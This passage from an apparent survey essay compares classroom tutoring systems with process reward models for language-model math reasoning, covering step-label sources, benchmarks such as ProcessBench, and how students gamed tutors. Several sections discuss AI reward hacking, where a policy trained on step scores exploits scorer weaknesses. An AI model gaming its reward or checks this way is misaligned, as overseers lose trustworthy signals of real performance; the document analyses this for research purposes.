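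The gap was still fairly small in 2024. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* adds each problem's difficulty and each student's ability to the Bayesian model, and infers which problems use the same skill. The extended model came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight datasets. That is close for an interpretable model, although 0.04 is several times the improvement that Beck and Chang got from their priors.

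In 2024, Shchepakin and colleagues still called Bayesian knowledge tracing the most widespread way to model student learning. One reason is that teachers want to know which skills a student lacks, as Pardos and Heffernan note, and a network trained to predict answers doesn't directly estimate that. Such a network has no separate values for guess rates and initial knowledge, so the dispute over them doesn't arise. But if a tutor uses the network to decide when a student can stop practicing, someone still has to decide what predicted success rate counts as mastery and whether success in the tutor is the right thing to predict.

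### Lucky success in a reward model

A PRM usually keeps no estimate of the solver's skill. It scores the steps of one solution, and the scores don't depend on how the language model that wrote it did on earlier problems. This is reasonable for checking a solution, since a correct step is correct whoever wrote it. In that respect, a PRM is closer to model tracing, which checks individual steps, than to knowledge tracing, which estimates what a student has mastered.

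However, the problem with guess and slip can return through the training labels. Some developers label a step by how often a language model goes on to reach the right answer from it. The model might do so 60% of the time from a sound step because the rest of the problem is hard, and also 60% of the time from a faulty step in another problem because there are only two possible answers. Both steps would get the same label. Scores fitted to observed success are therefore likely to confuse sound reasoning with luck unless other evidence distinguishes the two, as the test of factual knowledge did for the LISP students.

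A PRM processes the text of each line, an advantage over knowledge tracing, which uses only a string of right and wrong marks. The PRM might therefore still learn to tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. But if faulty lines often lead to right answers in its training data, training on the labels will do little to lower their scores.

To test the prediction, one could train a PRM on labels of this kind, using some problems that offer a choice of two answers and others that offer none. People would then collect faulty lines from new problems, and the PRM would score each line twice, once with two answers to choose from and once without. The line is equally faulty both times, so a PRM that scores soundness should give it about the same score. If the prediction is right, the line will score clearly higher with the two answers, and the gap will shrink if the training data also includes steps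 that people have checked for soundness. If there is no gap even without those checked steps, the text of the lines was enough and the prediction is wrong.

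## Students who gamed the Cognitive Tutor

The LISP student who picked whichever function still had no checkmark was taking answers from the tutor's display. Other students did similar things deliberately and far more often, using a tutor's responses to finish exercises without thinking about the material. Researchers call this gaming the system. Some students guessed systematically, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 or clicking every checkbox until the tutor accepted one. Others abused the hints, clicking past the general ones to reach the last, which gives the answer.

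Students have gamed teaching software for nearly as long as it has existed. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletypes. Some researchers later called the behavior "sleazing", a word from a high-school student. Baker wanted a term he could publish, so he held a contest to name it, and "gaming the system" won.

### Why step feedback makes guessing easy

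A tutor that checks each step immediately tells the student whether it is right and lets her try again with almost no penalty. The LISP tutor kept up with students by settling each decision as it arose, and settling steps one at a time also helps a student who guesses. If an exercise has ten steps with three options each, she needs about 20 tries in all. If the tutor checked only the finished exercise, she would have to find one combination out of 59,049.

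Guessing works less well when a student has to type an equation, but she can use the hints instead. The LISP tutor supplied the next symbol after two errors that matched no rule, so typing two nonsense words should have been enough to get the symbol.

An honest student can also guess repeatedly and leave a record that looks like gaming. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014), in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, recorded ten students thinking aloud while they used the physics tutor Andes. One entered the correct formula, W = F*d, but Andes marked it red because the student hadn't defined the variables. The student then tried "F: Force", "F: 24 N" and "F: 24.0 N", which Andes also marked red, and deleted both the definition and the formula. Students who kept retrying without a hint tended not to learn anything or correct the mistake, while those who asked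 for a hint tended to learn something or remember it. The evidence for these tendencies is limited, because the sample was tiny and only one person coded the recordings.

### Eight glances at each student

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 to find out how common gaming was in ordinary lessons. The students, from five classes at two suburban schools, spent two class periods on a tutor unit about scatterplots and took a test before and after. Two observers watched the students one at a time in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, out of the corner of an eye. They recorded whether the student was working, talking about the work, talking about something else, doing something else alone, doing nothing or gaming. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

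Students spent only 3% of their time gaming the tutor, compared with 11% talking about other things, and observers saw 24% of students game it at least once. Gaming was the only off-task behavior that correlated significantly with final test scores (r = −0.38), and the correlation was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for first test scores and general achievement. Lost time can't easily explain this, because off-task talk took up more time but had a weaker, non-significant correlation (−0.19).

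Students who gamed a lot also knew less to begin with, so Baker and colleagues compared them with students who had started equally low:

| Group | Students | First test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low first test | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The 24-point gap between the first two groups is large, but with only eight frequent gamers it was not quite significant (p = 0.10). The label "frequent" is also unreliable. Three percent of 563 is about 17 observations, and 17 students gamed at least once, so the observers probably saw most of them do it only once. A student observed eight times passed the 10% line if seen gaming once. Eight observations also cover less than three minutes of two class periods, so some students in the other groups probably gamed when nobody was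 looking. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between gaming and learning may be stronger than −0.38. But the study can't show how much of it is causal, since students chose whether to game.

Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger had already linked hint abuse to poorer learning in 2000. *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, from the Pittsburgh research center LearnLab, reports a later result from Aleven's group that 30% of students' actions were fast requests for help, one after another. That is much higher than 3%, but the figures needn't conflict, because the 3% is a share of time and the 30% is a share of actions. If 30 of a student's 100 actions are one-second clicks and the other 70 take 15 seconds each, the clicks take up less than 3% of her time.

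Aleven and Koedinger also found that students often failed to ask for a hint even after several errors. Discouraging hint requests to prevent gaming could therefore make things worse for these students.

### Making hints cost more

Cognitive Tutors had one defense against gaming from the start, because knowledge tracing counts a hinted step as wrong. A student who copies every answer from the hints can finish the exercise but not the section. With the example values used earlier, the estimated probability that she knows the skill stays near 0.11, and mastery requires 0.95.

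A patient student could still get through, because the tutor eventually ran out of exercises and assigned old ones again, and a student who remembered the answers could then get them right first time. Teachers also told Baker and colleagues that they moved slow students on to keep them from falling too far behind the class. The rule treats a student who reads a hint carefully and learns from it the same way as one who copies the answer, which gives honest students who watch their skill meters a reason not to ask for hints.

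Another remedy was to make students wait for hints. By 2005 Cognitive Tutors delayed the final hint, though nobody seemed to have tested whether this helped. *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (Murray and VanLehn, 2005) describes an experiment with 60 students and a calculus tutor. The program asked 27 of them to request help only if they really needed it, warned them of a substantial delay, and made them wait ten seconds for each hint. They averaged 7.4 requests, compared with 22.8 for the other 33.

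Overall, students with the delay learned no more than the others. Among the 28 students with the lowest scores on the first test, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). In both groups, students who asked for more help scored lower on the final test, even allowing for their earlier scores. If the requests themselves had been the main cause, cutting them by two thirds should have raised scores noticeably. More likely, struggling students asked for more help.

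A few students also found a way around the delay. When a student selected a step, the calculus tutor offered unprompted help about half the time, at random. These students selected a step, canceled and selected it again until the help appeared. In 2004 Baker and colleagues had warned of an "arms race" in which each redesign would lead to new ways of gaming. They also objected to changing the tutor for everybody when only a minority gamed it.

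### Detectors and extra exercises

A program that could recognize gaming as it happened would leave honest students alone. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* distinguishes two ways to build one: experts can write rules for what counts as gaming, or a learning algorithm can find patterns that predict human observers' judgements. The first is roughly the method behind model-tracing tutors and the second roughly the method behind PRMs, but gaming detectors apply them to how a student uses the tutor instead of to her algebra.

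In *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) used a learned model to detect gaming in Cognitive Tutors and written definitions of hint abuse and guessing to detect it in ASSISTments. They reasoned that if both detectors gave the same pattern of results, a bias in one was unlikely to be the cause.

Neither kind can detect what a student is thinking. Some students who click straight to the last hint treat it as a worked example and figure out why the answer is right. Ranganathan and colleagues say that most just copy the answer, but the clicks look the same in both cases.

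Once a detector flags a student, the tutor can show her a message, display a graph of her behavior to her and her teacher, or assign extra exercises on the material she skipped. These responses reduced gaming, and in a 2006 trial the extra exercises came with better learning among the students who gamed. The exercises seem the most sensible remedy, since a student who skipped material still needs to learn it. But that version of the tutor also had an animated dog that looked unhappy when a student gamed, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the exercises. The trials covered only about a week of lessons, and Baker and colleagues thought students might well find ways to defeat these measures over time.

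The 2004 paper proposed an "effort meter" next to the skill meter, which teachers could use in grading. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the meter would reward trying to learn, or "at least persuading the software you were attempting to learn". A detector that works well on students who don't know about it may do much worse once their grades depend on it.

Aleven's group tried teaching students to use help properly. Their Help Tutor had 57 production rules for when to ask for a hint, when to read one slowly and when to try a step alone. This approach assumes that students game the tutor because they don't know how to use help well. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* raises the possibility that they already know how but prefer a right answer now to the uncertain benefit of learning later. If so, more instruction in seeking help would make little difference.

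### The student or the lesson

In 2008, Baker and colleagues compared students' questionnaire answers with their rates of gaming and found little support for the most popular explanation, that some students care about finishing exercises and not about learning from them. Only one of seven questions about such goals was even marginally related to gaming, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.10). Students may not describe their goals accurately, but other attitudes measured by the same questionnaires did correlate with gaming. Among 323 ASSISTments users, those who said they were good at mathematics gamed less (r = −0.26), as did those who liked the class (r = −0.21). Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in gaming between students.

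General boredom doesn't explain much of the gaming either. In the 2004 study, frequent gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behavior, compared with 14% for students who never gamed. The detectors showed that students game on steps they personally find hard. This would explain how a little gaming could go with a large loss of learning, since students would be skipping the steps they most needed to practice. It doesn't explain why most students don't game when they reach a hard step.

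Lesson design may affect gaming more than students' attitudes do. A 2009 study compared Cognitive Tutor lessons on 79 features and found a set that accounted for 56% of the variation in gaming. With so many features, some would match the data by chance, and at least one published result was wrong. The researchers had reported more gaming in lessons without a problem scenario, and so without text to make them interesting. *Erratum*, by Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues, corrected this. Among lessons with text, less text went with more gaming, but lessons with no text had less gaming than that trend would predict. Baker later described an experiment, then in progress, that removed the suspect features from a tutor, a much better test than searching old data again.

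Supervision also affects whether students game the tutor. One of Baker's colleagues told him that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to, but Baker found that students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

The evidence probably means that weak students are more likely to game, and that the lesson determines how often they have a reason and an opportunity to do so. The lesson's role is more relevant to PRMs, because training a policy will exploit any weakness in the scorer, even though the policy has no dislike of mathematics.

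### Accuracy on honest work

Gaming suggests that a step scorer can be accurate when solvers are trying to solve the problem and still fail once they try to get high scores from it. If so, a PRM's accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of whether it is safe to train a policy on its scores, because the test solutions came from language models that weren't trying to score well on that PRM. Similarly, a tutor's early records came mostly from students who were trying to solve the exercises.

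Gaming a tutor differs from reward hacking in two ways. First, when a student clicks boxes until one turns green, every verdict she gets is correct, and the tutor errs only if it counts the green box as evidence that she understands. A PRM can also give wrong verdicts, and the tutoring studies offer little evidence about how solvers exploit such errors. Second, students game knowingly, on some steps, and may stop when a teacher is watching. Training puts steady pressure on every scored step without anyone intending to cheat, so reward hacking could be much more thorough than the gaming in these classrooms.

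To test the prediction, one could rank several PRMs by their accuracy on a fixed set of solutions, then train a separate copy of the same policy on each PRM's scores. At intervals, people would check the steps of new solutions to the same held-out problems and measure how often each PRM judged them correctly. Another copy, trained only on final answers, would show how much accuracy falls because any training changes how a policy writes. The prediction fails if the PRMs are as accurate on solutions from the policies trained on their scores as on solutions from the copy trained on final answers. It also fails if the PRMs that scored best on the fixed set reliably lose the least accuracy, because the fixed set would then have been a good guide to which PRMs to train on.

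## What a step label means: PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and their successors

A PRM learns to judge steps from labels, while a tutor relies on rules its developers wrote. A label can record a person's rating of a step, another model's rating, or how often a language model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. PRMs trained on any of these labels give each step a score, but what the score measures depends on the type of label.

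### Labels from people

In an early study at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

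A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of problems wrong, slightly more than the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's written solutions. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers were reached with at least one faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

The kind of label mattered less for reward models. Reward models were used to choose among solutions from the same language model. Among the chosen solutions with right answers, 4.4% contained a faulty step when the reward model was trained on answer labels, compared with 3.5% when it was trained on step labels. Annotators disagreed too often for that gap to mean much. The predictions of the reward model trained on answer labels matched the step labels more closely than the answer labels. This is plausible because on easy problems faulty working usually leads to a wrong answer.

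Six months later, a group at OpenAI reported on far more labels for harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The instructions gave labelers three options:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate, and any calculations in it are easy to verify.
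- **Positive:** the step is all of these and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

A labeler could therefore give a negative label to a true step that seemed unreasonable. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. The LISP tutor's developers faced a similar choice with `difference`, which worked but wasn't what an expert would write.

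Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one path. This is a sensible precaution against the trouble SQL-Tutor had with its stored queries.

In the first phase, labelers could continue a solution from a step they had approved. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative step. This kept labeling costs down and made the comparison with answer labels fairer, since both kinds of label show that a solution contains a mistake and step labels add only its location. The group also kept retraining its PRM and sent labelers the incorrect solutions that the latest version rated most highly.

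Training adjusts the PRM to make the labels as probable as possible under its scores. If positive and neutral steps count as 1 and negative steps as 0, the PRM minimizes this loss:

```
loss = − Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]
```

Here y is a step's label, r is the PRM's score for that step, and the sum covers all labeled steps. For the student who wrote 2x + 3 = 10, the first line has the label 1 and the second has 0. Scores of 0.97 and 0.08 give a loss of 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. If the PRM had given the second line 0.90, that line alone would have added 2.30. The third line, x = 3.5, adds nothing because labelers stopped before reaching it.

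Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM on 500 problems that they had kept out of training. It chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. It did better than majority voting or a reward model trained on answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The rule for combining step scores made little difference. Multiplying them gave 78.2%, and taking the minimum gave 77.6%. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

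The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the group also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels again gave better results, but these labels came from the large PRM because human labels would have cost too much.

### Labels from completions

To avoid that cost, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They could then label it without anyone reading it:

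1. Take a solution up to and including the step.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution several times. Wang and colleagues used eight completions.
3. Compare each final answer with the known answer.
4. For a soft label, record the share of completions that are right. For a hard label, record 1 if any completion is right and 0 if none is.

These are called Monte Carlo labels, after the general method of estimating a probability by repeated random trials. For the student's faulty line, 2x + 3 = 10, three of the eight completions might continue from the error and arrive at 3.5. In the other five, the completer might correct the error by multiplying the 3 by 2 as well, and arrive at 2. The faulty line would then get a soft label of 5/8, or 0.625, and a hard label of 1.

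| Step | Correct? | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3 = 10, in the word problem | no | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Sound first line of a hard problem | yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sound first line of a harder problem | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Math-Shepherd's labels accurately estimate the chance that a completer will reach the right answer from a given step, which is the wrong quantity if the developer wants to know whether the step is correct. Correctness depends only on the problem and the steps so far. The chance of success also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is, how good the completer is at noticing mistakes, and how easily it can guess the answer. Researchers call a model that predicts this chance a value model. Its predictions help a search program decide which partial solution to extend, but they don't establish whether a step is correct,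 just as a right answer in a tutor doesn't establish that the student knows the skill unless the tutor allows for guesses and slips.

Wang and colleagues checked the hard labels against their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K. The labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more, and they attributed the decline to false positives. This is likely, because each extra completion gives a faulty step another chance to be labelled 1. If a completer repairs a faulty step 5% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1 in 19% of cases with four completions and 34% with eight. False negatives are more common with fewer completions. If the completer succeeds from a sound step 10% of the time, the step gets a 0 in 66% of cases with four completions and 43% with eight.

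In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that hadn't trained on the questions gave markedly worse ones. *Athena* (2025) describes filtering out some of the errors by keeping a step only if a weak completer and a strong one give it the same label. This should remove many sound steps that the weak completer couldn't finish and many faulty ones that the strong completer repaired.

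Still, Monte Carlo labels were more accurate than labels made by comparing each step with a reference solution, which takes less computation. A rule that accepted a step only if its numerical result matched one in the reference was 75.0% accurate on the GSM8K steps, compared with 85.0% for completions from a medium-sized model. As in SQL-Tutor, matching against a stored solution marks a valid step as wrong if the solution doesn't contain it.

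### A test for finding the first error

For a while researchers judged PRMs mainly by best-of-n selection, which checks only whether the chosen answer is right. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests PRMs more directly. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A PRM has to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none.

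Three experts in doctoral-level mathematics labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the team brought in up to two more. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on the error's location less than half the time.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A PRM that finds the first error in 35.7% of flawed solutions and marks 87.3% of correct solutions as correct scores 2 × 35.7 × 87.3 / (35.7 + 87.3), or 50.7. A PRM that marks every solution as correct scores 0.

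The labels also showed that 3.5% of right answers in GSM8K rest on faulty working, as do 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labels depend on the assumption that right answers come from sound steps, and Wang and colleagues had measured the 86% accuracy on GSM8K, where this assumption holds most often.

### Three sources of labels compared

In January 2025, members of the same team compared PRMs trained on each kind of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues). They began with Monte Carlo labels and were disappointed, so they had a large language model judge each step of the same 860,000 solutions instead. They also trained one PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and another on the original Math-Shepherd data.

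| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The judge's labels were better on average, but the Monte Carlo labels were better on GSM8K, where solutions with right answers seldom contain faulty steps. Human labels did best overall with the least data, but the solutions were different too, so the advantage may not be due entirely to the labels.

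Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the four PRMs in almost the reverse order, and none of them beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-n selection rewards a PRM for accepting faulty steps. A strict PRM may reject a solution with the right answer but a faulty step and pick one with the wrong answer, which lowers its measured accuracy. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found their labels better than PRM800K on MATH, since they compared the two by best-of-n. They instead attributed the result to their dataset, which was four times as large and had solutions more like the ones they tested.

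Some PRMs had apparently become answer checkers. In four public models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If each solution is scored by its lowest step score, such a PRM ranks many solutions by how plausible their answers look.

The source of the labels also affects which aggregation rule works best. The last score did better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, successive scores estimate the chance of the same event, so multiplying them counts the same risk again at every step. The last estimate is based on the most information. Much of the conflict over aggregation rules probably comes from treating both kinds of score alike.

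Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions survived, and a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones. When they used only completions to label steps, the best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight completions failed. Requiring more completions to succeed before a step counted as correct made results steadily worse, perhaps because it marked more sound steps in hard problems as wrong.

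### Right answers from wrong steps

ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. These resemble the case that knowledge tracing handles badly, where a solver succeeds without the required knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give each PRM's accuracy on these solutions by dataset, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| PRM | Labels | First errors found, of 521 |
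|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 19 (4%) |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | People | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen 7B, final version | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen 72B, final version | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 342 (66%) |

The first three started from the same language model. The PRM trained only on observed success missed nearly all of these errors, while the one that also had the judge's evidence found more than half. This difference is good evidence for the prediction from knowledge tracing, but the test is incomplete because the training solutions differed as well as the labels, and nobody varied how easy the answers were to guess.

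### Errors that later steps repair

Labelers and completers also differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. For the three lines of the word problem, the labels would be roughly these:

| | 2(x + 3) = 10 | 2x + 3 = 10 | x = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| PRM800K | positive | negative | no label |
| Math-Shepherd, soft | near 1 | 0.625 | 0 unless a completion goes back |

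Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by testing only for the first error, since a later line may follow correctly from a false premise. That is reasonable for a short solution, but newer language models often correct their own mistakes and continue. A PRM should then give the faulty line a low score and raise the score once the mistake is fixed.

PRM800K has nothing to teach it this, because labeling stopped at the first error. The PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) keeps its scores low for good after a mistake. That corrects a fault in some earlier PRMs, which could score a step highly after a fatal error, but it makes no allowance for repairs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a PRM that estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability, a, is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound so far. The repair probability,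 b, is the chance that it fixes reasoning that wasn't. The score p is then the probability that the reasoning is now sound:

```
new p = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b
```

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that p is 0.97 after the first line. If the second line has a = 0.92 and b = 0.02, p falls to 0.08. If the third line then continues to x = 3.5, with a = 0.03 and b = 0.02, p is 0.09. If the third line instead corrects the second to 2x + 6 = 10, it might have b = 0.90, and p would rise to 0.91. The PRM learns about repairs mostly from whole solutions labeled by their outcome, so it may learn to recognize lucky endings as well as real repairs. To limit this, the developers used solutions that a language model had filtered for sound endings.

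### Labels from inside a model

Reliable labels were still "a central bottleneck" by October 2026, according to *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their labels come from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks and a router that sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. They found that steps tend to be better when the router strongly favors the subnetworks it picks and does so consistently throughout the step. They turned these signals into a score for each step and trained an ordinary PRM to predict it.

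To test the PRM, they had a language model rewrite its solution from the lowest-scoring step. Their PRM gave the best or equal-best accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task, with tasks that included mathematics, code and logic. On average, it beat the strongest rival PRM by about 1.5 points. One rival used Monte Carlo labels. Another used the method of *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which labels a step by how informative it is about the correct answer. That method had previously beaten Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench.

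The test shows that the scores are good for deciding where to start again, but not that low-scoring steps are wrong. Deng and colleagues rescale the signals within each solution, so even a flawless solution has a step that scores lowest. The labels also measure something like the model's confidence, and a model could well be less confident about a valid step of an unfamiliar kind.

### Verifiers that write critiques

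Scores replaced the tutors' rules but don't explain errors as those rules did. Some newer verifiers restore the explanation by writing a critique before they give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The solution it reviewed relied on the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly located the first error in that step. A conventional PRM has to score a step without such a test.

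These critiques came from general language models that were simply instructed to look for errors. In *R-PRM* (2025), the PRM itself writes an analysis of each step before judging it, which takes more computation per step.

Models that write critiques did well on ProcessBench from the start. In 2024, QwQ scored 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, while the best public PRM in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored 42.1. Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs then reached 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Researchers were still using Qwen's PRMs as baselines in September 2026. Because o1-mini is a small model from 2024 and language models have improved greatly since, these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models could check the same solutions.

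A PRM can also judge steps better than the language model it learned from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM trained without labels beat its source model, with F1 gains ranging from 8 points on GSM8K to 14 on OlympiadBench. The source model was poor at finding errors in flawed solutions, especially on harder problems.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both conventional PRMs and those that write critiques often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. One suggested cause is that training data contains more correct steps than wrong ones, even in solutions that fail, so verifiers learn to favor judging a step correct. In PRM800K, 73% of the labeled steps are correct, although only 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer.

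### Valid steps marked wrong

One prediction from the LISP tutor was that a PRM would reject more valid steps as the space of solutions widened. ProcessBench offers a rough check, because a PRM that finds an error in a correct solution must have rejected at least one valid step. Zhang and colleagues' larger PRM did this in 2% of correct solutions to GSM8K problems, 12% for MATH, 18% for OlympiadBench and 21% for Omni-MATH.

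Solution length explains little of the rise in false alarms from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm, but correct solutions average 5.1 steps in GSM8K and 7.4 in Omni-MATH. If false alarms were independent across steps, the rate per step would still rise eightfold, from about 0.4% to 3.2%.

The source of the labels made a larger difference. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's own Monte Carlo labels wrongly flagged errors in 59% of correct solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM trained with human labels and 3% with the judge's. Many sound steps in olympiad problems probably got a 0 because the completer couldn't reach the right answer from there. A tutor with a missing rule also marks sound steps wrong, but here the cause is the completer's limited ability to solve problems.

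These figures are consistent with the prediction but don't confirm it, because ordinary steps are also harder to check in harder problems. ProcessBench may also understate the effect. Its annotators had reference solutions and hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so they were more likely to disagree about a valid but unusual solution, and it was more likely to be among the 30% discarded.

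Outside mathematics, there is less evidence and less agreement about what makes a step good. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists one benchmark of flawed reasoning, MR-Ben, that covers logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code as well as mathematics. But such a benchmark mainly measures how many bad steps a PRM misses.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) inspected 450 step labels for programs' test cases and corrected 46 of them, or 10%. Reviewers may let doubtful labels stand, so the true error rate could be higher.

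*PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that answer questions by searching for documents. A language model labeled each step, and the researchers measured its agreement with a stronger model using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeler had to decide whether a thought added useful new information. The researchers note that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. That limits the effect on their system, but such low agreement is a bad sign for PRMs in subjects where most of the work is reasoning. If two capable models hardly agree on which thoughts are useful, a PRM trained on one model's labels will reject many that the other would accept.

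### Step labels and answer checks in training

Step labels had an advantage in early reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B on their PRM's scores, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using a reward model trained on answers instead raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. But this second reward model only predicted whether an answer was right. In current training on mathematics, a program usually compares the answer with the known one, and that reward is much harder to improve on.

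Step scores alone don't seem to beat an answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer checks as reliable but sparse, and PRMs as informative but prone to bias and reward hacking. Its method therefore keeps the answer check and adds step scores when the check can't distinguish a policy's attempts. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can make training less stable and solutions needlessly long.

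The clearest recent gains come from combining an answer check with a rating of the reasoning. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using an answer check, a language model's rating of the reasoning, and combinations of the two. On OlympiadBench, the model peaked at 46.3% with the answer check alone, and its accuracy eventually collapsed with the rating alone. Multiplying the two rewards gave 46.7%. The best method reached 51.3% by using the answer check for all solutions and the rating only to rank correct solutions against each other. This helped because the answer check provided less and less training signal as training went on. By the end, 69% of the groups of attempts were all right or all wrong, up from about 40%, and in those groups the answer check gave the policy no reason to prefer one attempt to another.

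Tan and colleagues' judge rated whole solutions rather than steps, so the result supports feedback on reasoning in general more than it supports step labels. Adding step rewards can also fail to help at all. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of dividing solutions into steps and several sources of reward, including a model judge and rules that matched intermediate values. None helped at any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. The rewards that looked plausible suited either linear algebra or logical inference but not both, so the researchers would have had to design new rewards for each subject, much as a tutor's developers have to write new rules.

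## Where one reasoning step ends and the next begins

A tutor's interface determines what counts as a step before the student starts. The LISP tutor judged symbols, Andes judged equations and vectors, and the first algebra tutor judged the contents of boxes. A language model writes free text, so whoever trains or uses a PRM has to decide where to divide that text into steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using PRMs to train DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The first is that it is "challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". The second is that it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. The third is that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

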